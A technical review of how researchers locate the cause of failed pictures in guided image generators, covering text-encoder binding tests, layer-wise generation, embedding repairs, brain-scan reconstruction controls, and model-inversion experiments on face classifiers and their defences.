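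If the same prompt works with different noise, the text encoder's output may still have been inadequate, because the noise may supply part of a pay phone's shape that the prompt failed to convey. The noise has as many values as the compressed picture, and the search moves it towards real examples. Running the chosen noise with an empty prompt would test this. If a pay phone still appeared, much of its shape would be coming from the noise. Samuel and colleagues report that their optimised noise doesn't carry over directly to other prompts, which suggests that the prompt still matters, but changing the prompt is a different test from removing it.

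Drawing many pictures from random noise avoids the problem because it uses no real examples. About half of Stable Diffusion's pictures of rare classes were already correct, so for many of these classes a few dozen attempts would show that the model can draw them. SeedSelect is more useful for classes that almost never come out right. It still gave poor pictures of concepts with only a handful of examples in LAION-2B, which the generator may be unable to draw.

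Later methods for rare concepts don't use reference pictures. *ADAPT* (2026) describes one called R2F, which uses GPT-4o to find a more common, related concept and includes it in an auxiliary prompt during generation. GPT-4o's output varies, which makes the pictures vary too, so *ADAPT* instead uses scores based on the image model's attention. With R2F, a correct picture of a "horned bearded spotted raccoon" can't have got its shape from a reference photograph. But R2F changes the prompt, so a correct picture doesn't show that the original prompt was adequate. The same is true of the iced coke in a tea cup.

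### Feeding in the features of a real picture

Some systems use brain scans to try to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. A decoder predicts features of the picture from brain activity, and a generator turns them into an image. The decoder acts as the guiding model, but either part could cause a bad reconstruction. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested the generator separately by giving it features computed directly from the original picture. A perfect decoder would produce these same features.

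Two systems based on diffusion models, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, produced pictures that had the right sort of content but did not closely resemble the originals. Better brain decoding could not have fixed this. In separate tests of Brain-Diffuser's features, those from VDVAE, a network that learns to compress pictures and restore them, gave close copies, but the CLIP features, which go through the diffusion model, did not. An older method called iCNN, which adjusts a picture until its features in the recognition network VGG19 match the target's, also came close to the originals.

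The decoder also had faults. Shirakawa and colleagues compared its predicted CLIP features with the true features of the test picture and of all 8,859 training pictures. The test picture was almost never the best match. When they removed whole groups of similar pictures, such as skiing scenes, from the training data, the decoder often failed to identify even one test picture as belonging to the missing group. It seems to have worked mostly as a classifier of familiar categories, while the diffusion model invented the details.

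This check distinguishes decoder failures from later ones, but it doesn't show whether a later failure comes from the CLIP features or the generator. If CLIP features don't record exactly where things are in a picture, no generator could restore the layout from them.

In an experiment with VGG19, the method of reconstruction affected how deep in the network pictures could be recovered from. Adjusting pixels directly worked reasonably well on features up to about the 11th of the network's 19 layers. An image network not trained on natural pictures reached the 13th layer, and a generator trained on them reached the 15th. Failure to recover a picture from the 13th layer by adjusting pixels therefore did not mean that the information was gone. The trained generator could have filled in some typical details itself, but it would be unlikely to match a picture's particular layout by chance.

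*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes a more direct test that involves training a new reconstruction network specifically for the features of a frozen image encoder. If the network can restore a detail that varies unpredictably between pictures, the features must contain information about it. If it can't, the features may lack that information, or the network may be too weak to use it.

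The generator needs to be tested with meaningless features as well as true ones, because a good generator can produce a convincing picture from almost anything. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data so that it no longer matched the pictures. They still got convincing results when they generated five images and kept the one closest to the target, as the StableDiffusionReconstruction study had done.

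Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(convincing result | real information) / P(convincing result | no real information)

In their illustrative figures, a reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time when it reflects the brain data and 90% of the time when it does not. The ratio of these two rates is only 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction reflects the data. If the test is instead whether the reconstruction can be matched to the right picture among 100 sufficiently similar ones, the rates might be 90% and 1%, a ratio of 90.

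*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, proposes measuring how far a system's score falls when it receives brain activity from a different trial. If the score falls only when the other trial involved a different category of picture, the system has decoded only the category. The review notes that nobody has validated this measure on independent data. The same control would be easy to run on a text-to-image system by giving the generator the embedding of another prompt and scoring the result against the original prompt.

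### Borrowing a generator trained on other pictures

The grass in Nguyen and colleagues' lawn mower picture may have come from either the generator or the classifier. They also tested their ImageNet generator with classifiers trained on other pictures. With one that recognised 205 kinds of places, the search produced good pictures of those places. With another that recognised 101 human activities in video frames, the pictures were recognisable but less sharp. The generator could therefore draw many things outside ImageNet's object classes.

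They also tested whether the generator could draw unnatural pictures when guided by a classifier trained on them. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. The photographs in the copies were cut into quarters and rearranged for one classifier, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With all three classifiers, the same generator mostly drew coherent objects in natural colours for the ordinary classes, and drew cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details for the altered ones. The generator's bias towards natural pictures was therefore not strong enough to hide what these classifiers had learned.

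This is some evidence that the grass in the lawn mower images comes from the classifier, but it is not conclusive. Rearranged quarters and swapped colours affect the whole picture, and a generator that can reproduce them might still add grass under a mower regardless of what the classifier learned. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on lawn mowers without grass and see whether the grass disappears.

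In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues checked what the generator could draw for specific classes. For "school bus", "tabby cat" and three others, the search usually didn't produce pictures of a whole object in a typical pose. Only 2% to 18% of the training photographs in these classes showed one. They moved those photographs into five new classes and trained another classifier. For the new classes, the same generator drew entire buses with wheels and windows, and cats facing forward. Since the generator could already draw these, the earlier pictures more likely reflected the varied photographs the first classifier was trained on.

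The borrowed generator had learned to reconstruct pictures from the features of one classifier, CaffeNet, and it gave its best results when CaffeNet was also the guiding model. Pictures made with GoogLeNet were worse, and those made with ResNet, whose design differs more from CaffeNet's, were worse still. ResNet was an accurate classifier, with the correct class among its top five predictions 93.3% of the time, so its poor pictures are not a sign that it had learned the classes badly. They may reflect a mismatch with the generator, or a gradient that weakened on its way through ResNet's 50 layers.

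## Testing the text encoder and tracing a prompt through the pipeline

The text encoder may not be the cause of a failed picture, even when the generator can draw a red cube beside a blue ball. Researchers can test the encoder without generating pictures, follow a prompt through the encoder's layers, or edit the embedding and check whether the picture improves.

### Captions as unordered words

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP could tell a correct caption from one with its parts swapped. For example, one photograph showed a crouched cat and an open door, and the swapped caption described an open cat and a crouched door. Across 28,748 of these attribute swaps, CLIP preferred the correct caption 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With swapped relations, such as a horse eating grass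 and grass eating a horse, CLIP averaged 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs. Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on the attribute swaps, so a model can do well on that part of the test.

A model that ignores word order is called a bag-of-words model. CLIP can do well in training as a bag-of-words model because it only has to pick the true caption out of a batch of unrelated ones. The batch is very unlikely to include a caption that reverses the roles of the horse and the grass, so recognising the two is enough. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in two standard tests of matching captions to photographs, most models lost little accuracy.

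They speculated that this weakness explains why image generators with a CLIP encoder do poorly on relations, and why Imagen, which uses T5, does better. Their test doesn't establish this, because it involves CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder and the comparison between the two. Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder, so the low scores might come from parts of CLIP that the generator doesn't use.

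### Reading the text embedding by itself

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested text encoders without using images. They froze each encoder and trained a T5 model to reconstruct web captions from the single embedding vector the encoder produces for each caption. They then checked whether the model could reconstruct simple but often unusual prompts, such as "a crab lifting a rhino".

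The rebuilt prompt matched the original exactly in 13.2% of cases for a small version of CLIP and 28.5% for a larger one. It matched in 92.9% of cases for a T5 encoder that the researchers had trained to preserve captions, so a single vector can hold nearly everything in these prompts. For the larger CLIP, the match rate was 48.4% on prompts like "a cat and a dog", but only 23.6% when each animal had its own colour or other adjective.

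Kamath and colleagues also compared these results with CLIP's ability to match captions to photographs. When the rebuilt text was wrong for either of two similar captions, the larger CLIP failed to choose the right pictures 96% of the time. When both captions were rebuilt correctly, it still failed 59% of the time. They conclude that being able to recover the text is necessary but not sufficient for correct matching.

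If the T5 decoder fails to rebuild a caption, the embedding may still contain the information. The decoder favours common phrasings, so it might write "a dog chasing a cat" when the caption says the reverse. Exact matching also penalises trivial errors. And Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token rather than one for the whole caption, so it may get information that the single vector loses.

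Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, ran an easier test on the same kind of single vector. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that only compute weighted sums, to read the colour of a particular object from a CLIP embedding, and tested them on combinations of colour and object that were not in the probes' training data. On scenes of simple coloured shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings, compared with about 12% for guessing. But CLIP was right only 58% of the time when choosing between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped.

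CLIP's 100% on text is 88 points above the 12% baseline, but that gap overstates the result. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to report which colours were present without linking them to objects, and probes still got 85% from those text embeddings (66% from the image embeddings). Some information about word arrangement evidently survives even when training does nothing to encourage it. CLIP's text score is only 15 points higher than the score for these encoders.

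They then inserted a matrix A into the comparison and left both encoders frozen:

score = f_image(picture) · A f_text(caption)

They trained the matrix A on captions with correct and swapped colours, and accuracy rose from 58% to 95%. A is the same for every caption, so the information about which colour belongs to which object must already have been in the embeddings, in a form that CLIP's ordinary comparison doesn't use. On Yuksekgonul and colleagues' photographs, accuracy rose from 63% to 82% for relations but only from 63% to 69% for attributes. Retraining all of CLIP on similar captions reached only 71% on attributes, so real photographs may pose a problem that a new alignment can't solve.

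These results fit with those of Kamath and colleagues, because a probe that picks one of eight colours for a known object needs much less information from the embedding than a decoder that has to reproduce an entire unfamiliar sentence. For image generation, the findings mean that CLIP's poor performance at matching images to captions is weak evidence against its text encoder. Poor matching matters more when CLIP's score guides the generator, as in GLIDE, or is used to evaluate the images.

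### Newer encoders

Even when a probe can read information from an embedding, that information may not follow a simple rule. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) fitted probes that assume an object's features combine by multiplication. The probes recognised new objects in the embeddings of vision models trained from scratch for the purpose. With CLIP, they learned to recognise separate concepts but almost never recognised whole objects. A generator might likewise have trouble learning a general way to read from CLIP which features belong to which object.

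*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) measured 18 text encoders in current use, again without pictures. For each encoder, it compared the distance between the embeddings of a caption and its swapped version with the largest distance that the encoder's smoothness allows. Every encoder reached only about 25–35% of its limit. Because there was room to keep the two captions further apart, the paper attributes the small distances to the training objective and the way these encoders represent captions.

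Recent models that combine language and vision do much better on simple swaps. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), models such as Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL got more than 88% right when two objects exchanged attributes. Their accuracy fell sharply on other binding tests, but not on recognising single objects and colours. These tests again include pictures, so they don't measure how well the models' language part would work as a text encoder.

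### Drawing from the middle of the encoder

A text encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the generator normally receives only the last layer's output. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, gave it the output of earlier layers instead:

picture from layer l = Diff(norm(hˡ))

Here hˡ is the set of token vectors after layer l, norm is the encoder's usual final rescaling, and Diff is the unchanged diffusion model. The method requires no training. The researchers tested two systems, Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a CLIP encoder and DeepFloyd with a T5-XXL encoder, and generated four images from every fourth encoder layer. People and GPT-4V judged the images.

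With DeepFloyd, a single object usually appeared correctly between layers 4 and 16, a coloured object between 16 and 20, and two coloured objects only between 20 and 24. Pictures from early layers often showed the right things in the wrong relation. For the prompt "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer gave a cake on a cloud.

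For most kinds of prompt, between 10% and 25% of cases failed at the last layer, and Toker and colleagues sorted these failures into two types. In a complete failure, no layer gives a correct picture. In the other type, a middle layer does but the last layer does not. About 80% of failures with simple prompts (one coloured object, or two objects in a relation) were of this second type, which was less common with two coloured objects and very rare with famous people and unfamiliar animals.

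When a middle layer's output produces the right image, it shows that the generator can draw the thing and that the encoder represented it well enough at that layer. The failure then comes from what the later layers do to the representation, or from how the generator responds to the result. The success is informative because the generator was never trained on the output of middle layers, which should, if anything, have made success harder.

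But some of the 80% could be luck, because a prompt has several middle layers at which it can succeed and only the last layer at which it can fail. If each of three middle layers had a 40% chance of producing a correct picture, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of cases, even if none of them was better than the last layer. Generating many new pictures from both the successful layer and the last layer would show whether the difference is real.

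Complete failures are harder to attribute. Toker and colleagues presume that the encoder mostly lacks the information for rare animals and famous people. But every picture came from the same generator, and if that generator can't draw a dik-dik (a small antelope), it would fail at every encoder layer even if the encoder were perfect. Giving the generator different starting noise, or a learned word, would help distinguish these explanations.

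The researchers looked more closely at prompts with two coloured objects that failed at least 75% of the time. In 40% of these cases for DeepFloyd and 70% for Stable Diffusion, at least one object never appeared correctly at any earlier layer. In "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black throughout, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. In the remaining cases, each object had the right colour at some layer, but the last layer failed to combine them. For "a green cat and a blue rocket", the system drew both objects correctly in separate pictures, although its final picture looked as wrong as the one for the bird and the bear.

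### Which words affect which

Inside the encoder, words exchange information through attention, a mechanism that mixes the vectors of other tokens into each token's own vector. Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, measured how much token j contributes to token i in one layer:

contribution = ‖ Σₕ aʰᵢⱼ vʰⱼ Wʰ ‖

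Each layer has several attention heads h that run in parallel. The weight a measures how strongly token i attends to token j, v is the information from token j, and W converts that information for use in the next layer.

In "a green bench and a red car", the word "car" should draw more on "red" than on "green", but in CLIP's last layer it drew heavily on "green". Across 780 colour prompts, the second object drew more on the wrong colour in that layer 65.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Llama 3 8B, a language model. T5 also made fewer such errors than CLIP, although Zarei and colleagues counted errors in both directions for T5 and in only one for CLIP.

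Misdirected attention in CLIP's last three layers often accompanies wrong colours in the pictures, but it is probably only a minor cause of them. When Zarei and colleagues blocked the wrong attention links in those layers and strengthened the right ones, the colour score rose by only 2.93%. Attention could still matter more than this result suggests if mistakes in earlier layers had already caused the errors.

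### Repairing the embedding

Zarei and colleagues also bypassed the encoder. For each prompt, they collected pictures that matched it, froze the generator of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and adjusted the embedding until it best helped the generator remove noise from those pictures. The adjusted embedding goes straight to the generator, unlike a learned word, which still passes through the encoder. BLIP-VQA, a question-answering model, scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The colour score rose from 0.36 to 0.75, texture from 0.43 to 0.73, and shape from 0.36 to 0.59.

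The generator could evidently draw most of these combinations. The result is weaker evidence about CLIP, because an embedding adjusted to fit correct pictures may contain details that no text encoder could have derived from the prompt.

Their practical method, WiCLP, is a better test of the encoder. It applies one learned linear formula to every prompt:

new vector for token i = old vector + W · (vectors of tokens i − 2 to i + 2) + b

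The same noise-removal objective trains W and b while the encoder and generator stay frozen. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this raised the colour score from 0.377 to 0.538. People comparing the pictures preferred WiCLP's in 51.9% of cases and the original model's in 34.6%. Their opinion matters because the researchers had used the question-answering score both to choose the training pictures and to evaluate the method.

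The formula is the same for every prompt, so it can't specify whether the book or the vase should be red. But in these prompts the colour comes directly before its object, so mixing neighbouring tokens might attach "red" to "book" without relying on CLIP's understanding of the sentence. A version that changed each token independently of its neighbours reached 0.484, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on mixing. That part must come from information already in each token's vector, which the generator had been using poorly.

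The same is true of T5, the text encoder in DeepFloyd. For the prompt "a red book and a yellow vase", an adjusted embedding raised a smaller DeepFloyd model's score from 0.435 to 0.912. WiCLP raised that model's average score over 300 prompts from 0.464 to 0.516.

### A warning sign in the token vectors

In October 2026, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, reported a signal in CLIP's output that is associated with missing objects and colours. They calculate the entropy of each token's vector c, which has d entries:

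pⱼ = |cⱼ| / Σₖ |cₖ|

H = −(1 / log d) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

The entropy is close to 1 if the vector's size is spread evenly over its entries, and lower if a few entries dominate. Objects and colours mentioned later in a prompt had higher entropy, and the generator was more likely to omit them or draw them wrongly. The difference in entropy remained when the researchers compared the same nouns in early and late positions, so it wasn't due to different words. It was very consistent but small, averaging 0.0033.

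Hong and colleagues also tested whether this property affects the pictures. Vectors with high entropy tend to point in a direction that CLIP's vectors share. Rotating a concept's vector towards that direction raised the rate of lost concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and rotating it away lowered the rate to 22.3%. Equally large changes in random directions made almost no difference. This is much better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, though most of the losses remained even after the vector was rotated away.

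A second experiment blocked attention to a colour word in CLIP's first layer, and the requested concept went missing 58.5 percentage points more often. Blocking it in a middle layer added only 1 point. Blocking attention to words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer added 1.5 points, even though this changed the embedding 8.4 times as much. The first layer is apparently where CLIP connects an object with its colour. But the experiment shows only that the system depends on this connection, and ordinary failures may occur with it intact.

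First-layer attention in one CLIP encoder also distinguished correct colour-object pairs from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.98, but this fell to 0.63 among pairs the same distance apart. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct pair scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Word distance could explain much of the higher score, because colours usually stand next to their objects and attention tends to favour nearby words.

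The TIE method edits the embedding once before generation, with no training. It strengthens concepts with high entropy, moves each colour's vector closer to its object's, and pushes unrelated vectors apart. The table compares its effect with WiCLP's. The tests differ somewhat, so the same generator has different starting scores.

| Generator | Edit to the embedding | Colour score before | Colour score after |
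|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | WiCLP | 0.377 | 0.538 |
| SDXL | WiCLP, trained on better pictures | 0.577 | 0.780 |
| SDXL | TIE | 0.594 | 0.700 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | WiCLP, trained on better pictures | 0.816 | 0.821 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | TIE | 0.777 | 0.783 |

The edits helped the older generators a lot and the newer ones hardly at all. The newer ones also receive T5's embeddings and scored higher before the edits, so their remaining errors seem to need a different fix.

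### Predicting failures from the prompt

In *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, Wu and Summa (October 2026) compared how well an encoder's output predicts failures with how well changing that output prevents them. They wrote 216 pairs of prompts that differ only in an attribute. One prompt in each pair has a common combination of object and attribute, such as "a studio photo of a green pear", and the other has a rare one, such as a blue pear. Other pairs contrast a black cat with a glass one, or a yellow banana with a metallic one.

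For each prompt they also embedded its parts separately (the attribute, the object and the context) and tried to rebuild the full embedding h from them. The residual is the share that the rebuilt version ĥ misses:

R = ‖h(prompt) − ĥ(attribute, object, context)‖ / ‖h(prompt)‖

The simplest version of ĥ adds the three embeddings. Other versions multiply each embedding by a learned matrix first, or add a term for the interaction between attribute and object. Wu and Summa fitted these formulas only to common prompts, then combined the residuals into a score for each prompt.

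The score separated common from rare prompts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 for the encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and for the T5 encoder of Stable Diffusion 3. Word frequency alone gave 0.79. The perfect separation is less remarkable because the researchers chose strange prompts as the rare ones and fitted the formulas only to ordinary prompts. But the rare prompts still had higher residuals in 140 pairs matched more closely on features such as frequency and length, so the score reflects more than unusual words.

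It also predicted which pictures would have errors. Measured against 4,320 judgments by a question-answering model, its AUC was 0.89 for wrong or missing attributes and 0.85 for binding errors. Among the rare prompts, those with higher scores failed more often (a rank correlation of 0.68).

The 0.89 may not come from the text encoder alone. Besides the residuals, the combined score includes features that draw on attention inside the generator, and Wu and Summa warn against crediting its predictions to the text without recalculating them. The text part accounted for nearly all of the separation between common and rare prompts, so it may well predict failures too, but they report no figure for how well it does so alone.

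If the large residual caused the failures, shrinking it should help. Wu and Summa trained small adapters to make the embeddings of rare prompts more like those of common ones. The residual fell, but the colour score (the fraction of the object's area that has the requested colour) didn't change on the seven prompts where it was usable. In a separate test on six prompts, an adapter that changed each token lowered the score by 0.068, while an edit further downstream, to the generator's attention to the prompt, raised it by 0.027.

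The downstream gain is small and rests on very little data. All six prompts must have improved, because the reported p-value of 0.031 is the lowest the test can give with six prompts. On 52 prompts, strengthening attention to the colour word in one late block of the generator raised the score by only 0.006 in SDXL and 0.008 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Neither result was significant once Wu and Summa allowed for the number of blocks they had tried. In another SDXL test, the background shifted towards the requested colour about as much as the object did, so part of the improvement may come from tinting the whole picture rather than binding the colour to the object.

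They found a similar mismatch inside the generator. Attention in one early block differed most clearly between common and rare prompts, but strengthening attention there had no detectable effect on colour.

### Prediction and cause

An encoder's output can predict failures that the encoder didn't cause. Blue pears are rare in captions, which may give "blue pear" an unusual embedding. They are also rare in pictures, so the generator has few examples to learn from. The unusual embedding would then correlate with bad pictures even if it contained all the information the generator needed.

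A score can predict failures accurately even when the fault lies entirely in the generator. Suppose the encoder is perfect, and the generator gets 90 of 100 common prompts right but only 40 of 100 rare ones. A score based only on whether each prompt is common or rare would predict failures with an AUC of 0.77. A score that also ranked the rare prompts by rarity could do better.

The adapter experiment is more informative than the prediction because it manipulates the suspected cause. It suggests that the residual is mainly a symptom, but it doesn't rule out a problem in the encoder, since making "blue pear" more like an ordinary prompt could remove the information that distinguishes it from "green pear". The loss of colour accuracy with the token adapter fits this explanation.

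WiCLP shows that embedding repair can work. Like Wu and Summa's adapters, it changes only the embedding, but it improved colours considerably in several generators. The results differ because the training objectives differ. Wu and Summa trained their adapters to reduce the residual, whereas WiCLP was trained to help the generator remove noise from correct pictures. Wu and Summa accept this and limit their conclusion to adapters trained to reduce the residual.

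WiCLP's success doesn't show that the encoder caused the failures either, because changing the encoded prompt can compensate for a weakness in the generator. Changing the generator can likewise compensate for a weakness in the encoder. ORCA improved binding somewhat by changing the generator's training while leaving both encoders unchanged. If a repair to either component can help, its success doesn't show which one was at fault.

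The embedding's contents are better evidence. If an encoder gives no usable information about something, as T5 did with the spelling of many common words, the encoder is at fault. But the embedding already contained the information if one fixed formula is enough to make the generator use it, and the problem is then more likely a mismatch between the two networks.

Wu and Summa didn't test WiCLP on their own prompts. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of adapter on the same rare combinations and score the object and the background separately. If WiCLP made pears blue while the residual stayed large, the residual is unlikely to be what kept them green.

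## Experiments in which the guiding model's knowledge is set in advance

A failed picture is easier to interpret when we already know what the guiding model learned. Researchers can arrange this by controlling its training, for example by scrambling the labels, masking most of every photograph, or rewarding its use of patterns that people can't see. They then use the model to guide a generator and check whether the pictures reflect that training.

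Most experiments of this kind use model inversion, not to steal private data but to measure what a classifier's guidance reveals.

### Model inversion as a measurement

The classifier usually recognises a fixed set of people, and the generator was trained on photographs of other people. Zhou and colleagues note that the search usually recovers a representative example of a class rather than all of its training pictures.

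Training the generator and the classifier on different people makes it easier to tell which network a likeness came from. The generator has learned what faces look like in general but was not trained on images of the target person, so a good likeness must come from the classifier.

In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) introduced this use of a generator and tested how much it could do alone. They attacked three classifiers, each trained on 1,000 celebrities. The generator never produced the right person without a classifier, but did so in 28% to 46% of cases with one, depending on the classifier. When they also gave the generator photographs with the middle of the face covered, it got 34% right by itself and about 80% with a classifier's guidance, so only the difference is due to the guiding model.

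The usual success score is attack accuracy, measured with a classifier separate from the target. Using a separate classifier matters because, when Zhang and colleagues searched raw pixels without a generator, the target classified the resulting patterns as the right people, but the separate classifier did so for practically none of them.

Another measure uses FaceNet, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers so that photographs of the same person lie close together. The score is the distance from the reconstruction to the nearest training photograph in the target class, so a lower score means a closer likeness.

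### The argument that accurate classifiers must reveal their classes

Zhang and colleagues argued that a highly accurate classifier can't avoid exposing what its classes look like. In the simplest case, the attacker has no partial photograph and combines general knowledge of pictures, p(x), with the classifier f by Bayes' rule, as in the product formula at a guidance scale of 1. The classifier's predictive power for class y is the average amount by which seeing a real picture of that class raises the log-probability of the correct label:

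U_f(y) = average over real pictures of y of [log p_f(y | x) − log p_f(y)]

The KL divergence measures how far the attacker's distribution is from the true distribution of pictures of y. Substituting Bayes' rule into it gives

KL(true ‖ attacker's) = constant − U_f(y)

The constant is the same for every classifier, so greater predictive power always brings the attacker closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the more general case where the attacker already knows part of the picture. They also varied the number of training pictures and two common training techniques and found that inversion generally worked better on classifiers with more predictive power.

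But the theorem describes an ideal attacker, who knows p(x) exactly and can recover the whole distribution. A real search uses a generator's approximation of p(x) and looks for a high-scoring picture. Predictive power also includes every pattern that helps the classifier, even those a person couldn't see.

### Memorised labels and hidden pixels

In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested the related belief that faces leak because a classifier retains too much information about its training photographs. Their main experiments used ResNet-152 classifiers and FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. The generator was StyleGAN-2, trained on faces of other people.

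In one experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that each "person" became a random mixture of photographs. A classifier can learn such labels only by memorising them. Their classifier gave 99.6% of the training photographs the assigned label but did no better than chance on new ones. Inversion failed, with a FaceNet distance of 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a classifier trained on the correct labels. The smaller ResNet-18 gave almost the same distances (1.251 and 0.781). The researchers did not report attack accuracy for this experiment, because a shuffled label no longer stands for a person.

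A network can memorise the label assigned to each photograph without retaining what the photograph looks like. It has to tell the photographs apart and retain about nine bits for each one (the base-2 logarithm of 530). Model inversion mostly recovers a typical face, and a random mixture of people doesn't have one. The experiment shows that a network can retain a great deal about its training set without this kind of search producing a recognisable face, though another method might still extract individual photographs.

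Zhang and colleagues had found the reverse pattern with handwritten digits. They trained classifiers with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training picture can affect the model. Inversion still revealed more than the generator could by itself, and stricter limits made little difference. The researchers suggested that learning less about individual pictures may even help a classifier learn the general features of a class.

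Torp and colleagues also trained a new classifier on photographs with most of their pixels hidden. They first learned a single mask for all the photographs, which kept only the most useful pixel positions. For ResNet-152, the mask removed 97.8% of the pixels, leaving about 1,100 of 50,176.

Inverting the masked classifier still produced the right person 59.2% of the time. The fairest comparison is with a classifier that was trained on whole photographs but stopped early, so that its accuracy on new photographs was about the same (91.7%, against 91.0% for the masked classifier). Inverting that classifier produced the right person 63.4% of the time. With a newer search method, IF-GMI, the rates were 86.0% for the masked classifier and 88.6% for the other.

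This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because about 1,100 pixels, as many as in a 33-by-33 thumbnail, were evidently enough for the classifier to identify a face, which it usually did. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so removing 97.8% of them removes a much smaller share of the information. The classifier had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it had already learned from complete pictures of other things.

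The hidden pixels matter more for interpreting successful pictures. The classifier was trained on photographs without those pixels, so Torp and colleagues attribute the filled-in areas to what the generator had learned about faces. A reconstruction can therefore get its identity from the guiding model and much of its detail from the generator.

### A measure of dependence that doesn't predict reconstruction

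Several defences against model inversion aim to make a classifier's internal values depend less on the input picture. Researchers in this field often measure that dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

HSIC(X, Z) = ‖E[φ(X) ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ‖²

X is the picture, Z is the output of one of the network's main blocks, and E is an average over pictures. The functions φ and ψ turn X and Z into long lists of features. HSIC is zero if no feature of X varies together with any feature of Z.

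Torp and colleagues measured it after each of ResNet-152's four main blocks. The BiDO defence penalises HSIC during training. TL-DMI trains only the later layers on the private faces, and NegLS makes the classifier overconfident.

| Classifier | Attack accuracy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
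| BiDO, adjusted to lower HSIC | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| NegLS | 16.0% | 71.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.6 |

TL-DMI and NegLS blocked most reconstructions without lowering HSIC. BiDO with its usual settings did not lower HSIC either. When the researchers changed those settings, HSIC fell sharply in three blocks, but inversion worked slightly better.

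They conclude that reducing HSIC does not protect the training data. The table supports this for HSIC as researchers normally measure it, but not for information in general. Even in the adjusted BiDO classifier, HSIC was still 71.8 after the last block. That block receives only the third block's output, so the third block's output must contain all the information about the picture that the last block's does. The HSIC of 9.3 after the third block therefore can't mean that most of the information had been lost. HSIC apparently depends on how the network arranges information as well as on how much there is.

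### Training on patterns that people can't see

Torp and colleagues propose that reconstruction depends on which features a classifier uses. Classifiers use both robust features, which are mostly visible, and non-robust features. The non-robust features also predict the label, even on new photographs, but they are imperceptible and tiny changes can destroy them.

Torp and colleagues' first evidence was a correlation across 18 classifiers, some with no defence and others with BiDO, TL-DMI or a similar defence called MID. They predicted attack accuracy against each classifier from its accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs with adversarial changes of three very small sizes. These four measures explained about 93% of the variation, though accuracy on ordinary photographs added almost nothing to the other three. Eighteen classifiers is a small sample for four predictors. As they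 had expected, the relationship also did not hold for defences such as NegLS, which disrupt the gradients that the search follows.

To test for causation, they developed Anti Adversarial Training (AT-AT). During training, it takes a photograph of one person and finds a tiny change δ that makes the classifier name someone else. Ordinary adversarial training would teach the classifier to ignore δ and keep naming the person in the photograph. AT-AT teaches it to follow δ and name the other person. It minimises the average of

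loss(x, y) + λ · min over small δ of loss(x + δ, y′)

where y is the person in the photograph and y′ is the other person. The left-hand loss keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary photographs. The right-hand loss rewards it for trusting an imperceptible pattern over the visible face.

The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 classifiers on FaceScrub and randomly chose five to receive AT-AT. Attack accuracy averaged 84% for the ordinary classifiers and 6.5% for those that received AT-AT. The next table compares individual ResNet-152 classifiers from their experiments.

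| Training | Accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 88.2% | 0.768 |
| 97.8% of pixels hidden | 91.0% | 59.2% | 0.819 |
| AT-AT | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.224 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1% | Not reported | 1.249 |

Inversion failed about equally badly for the AT-AT classifier and the one trained on shuffled labels. But the AT-AT classifier identified almost 94% of new photographs, while the other had learned nothing that helped it recognise anyone. These distances therefore can't be used to tell which classifier could recognise the faces.

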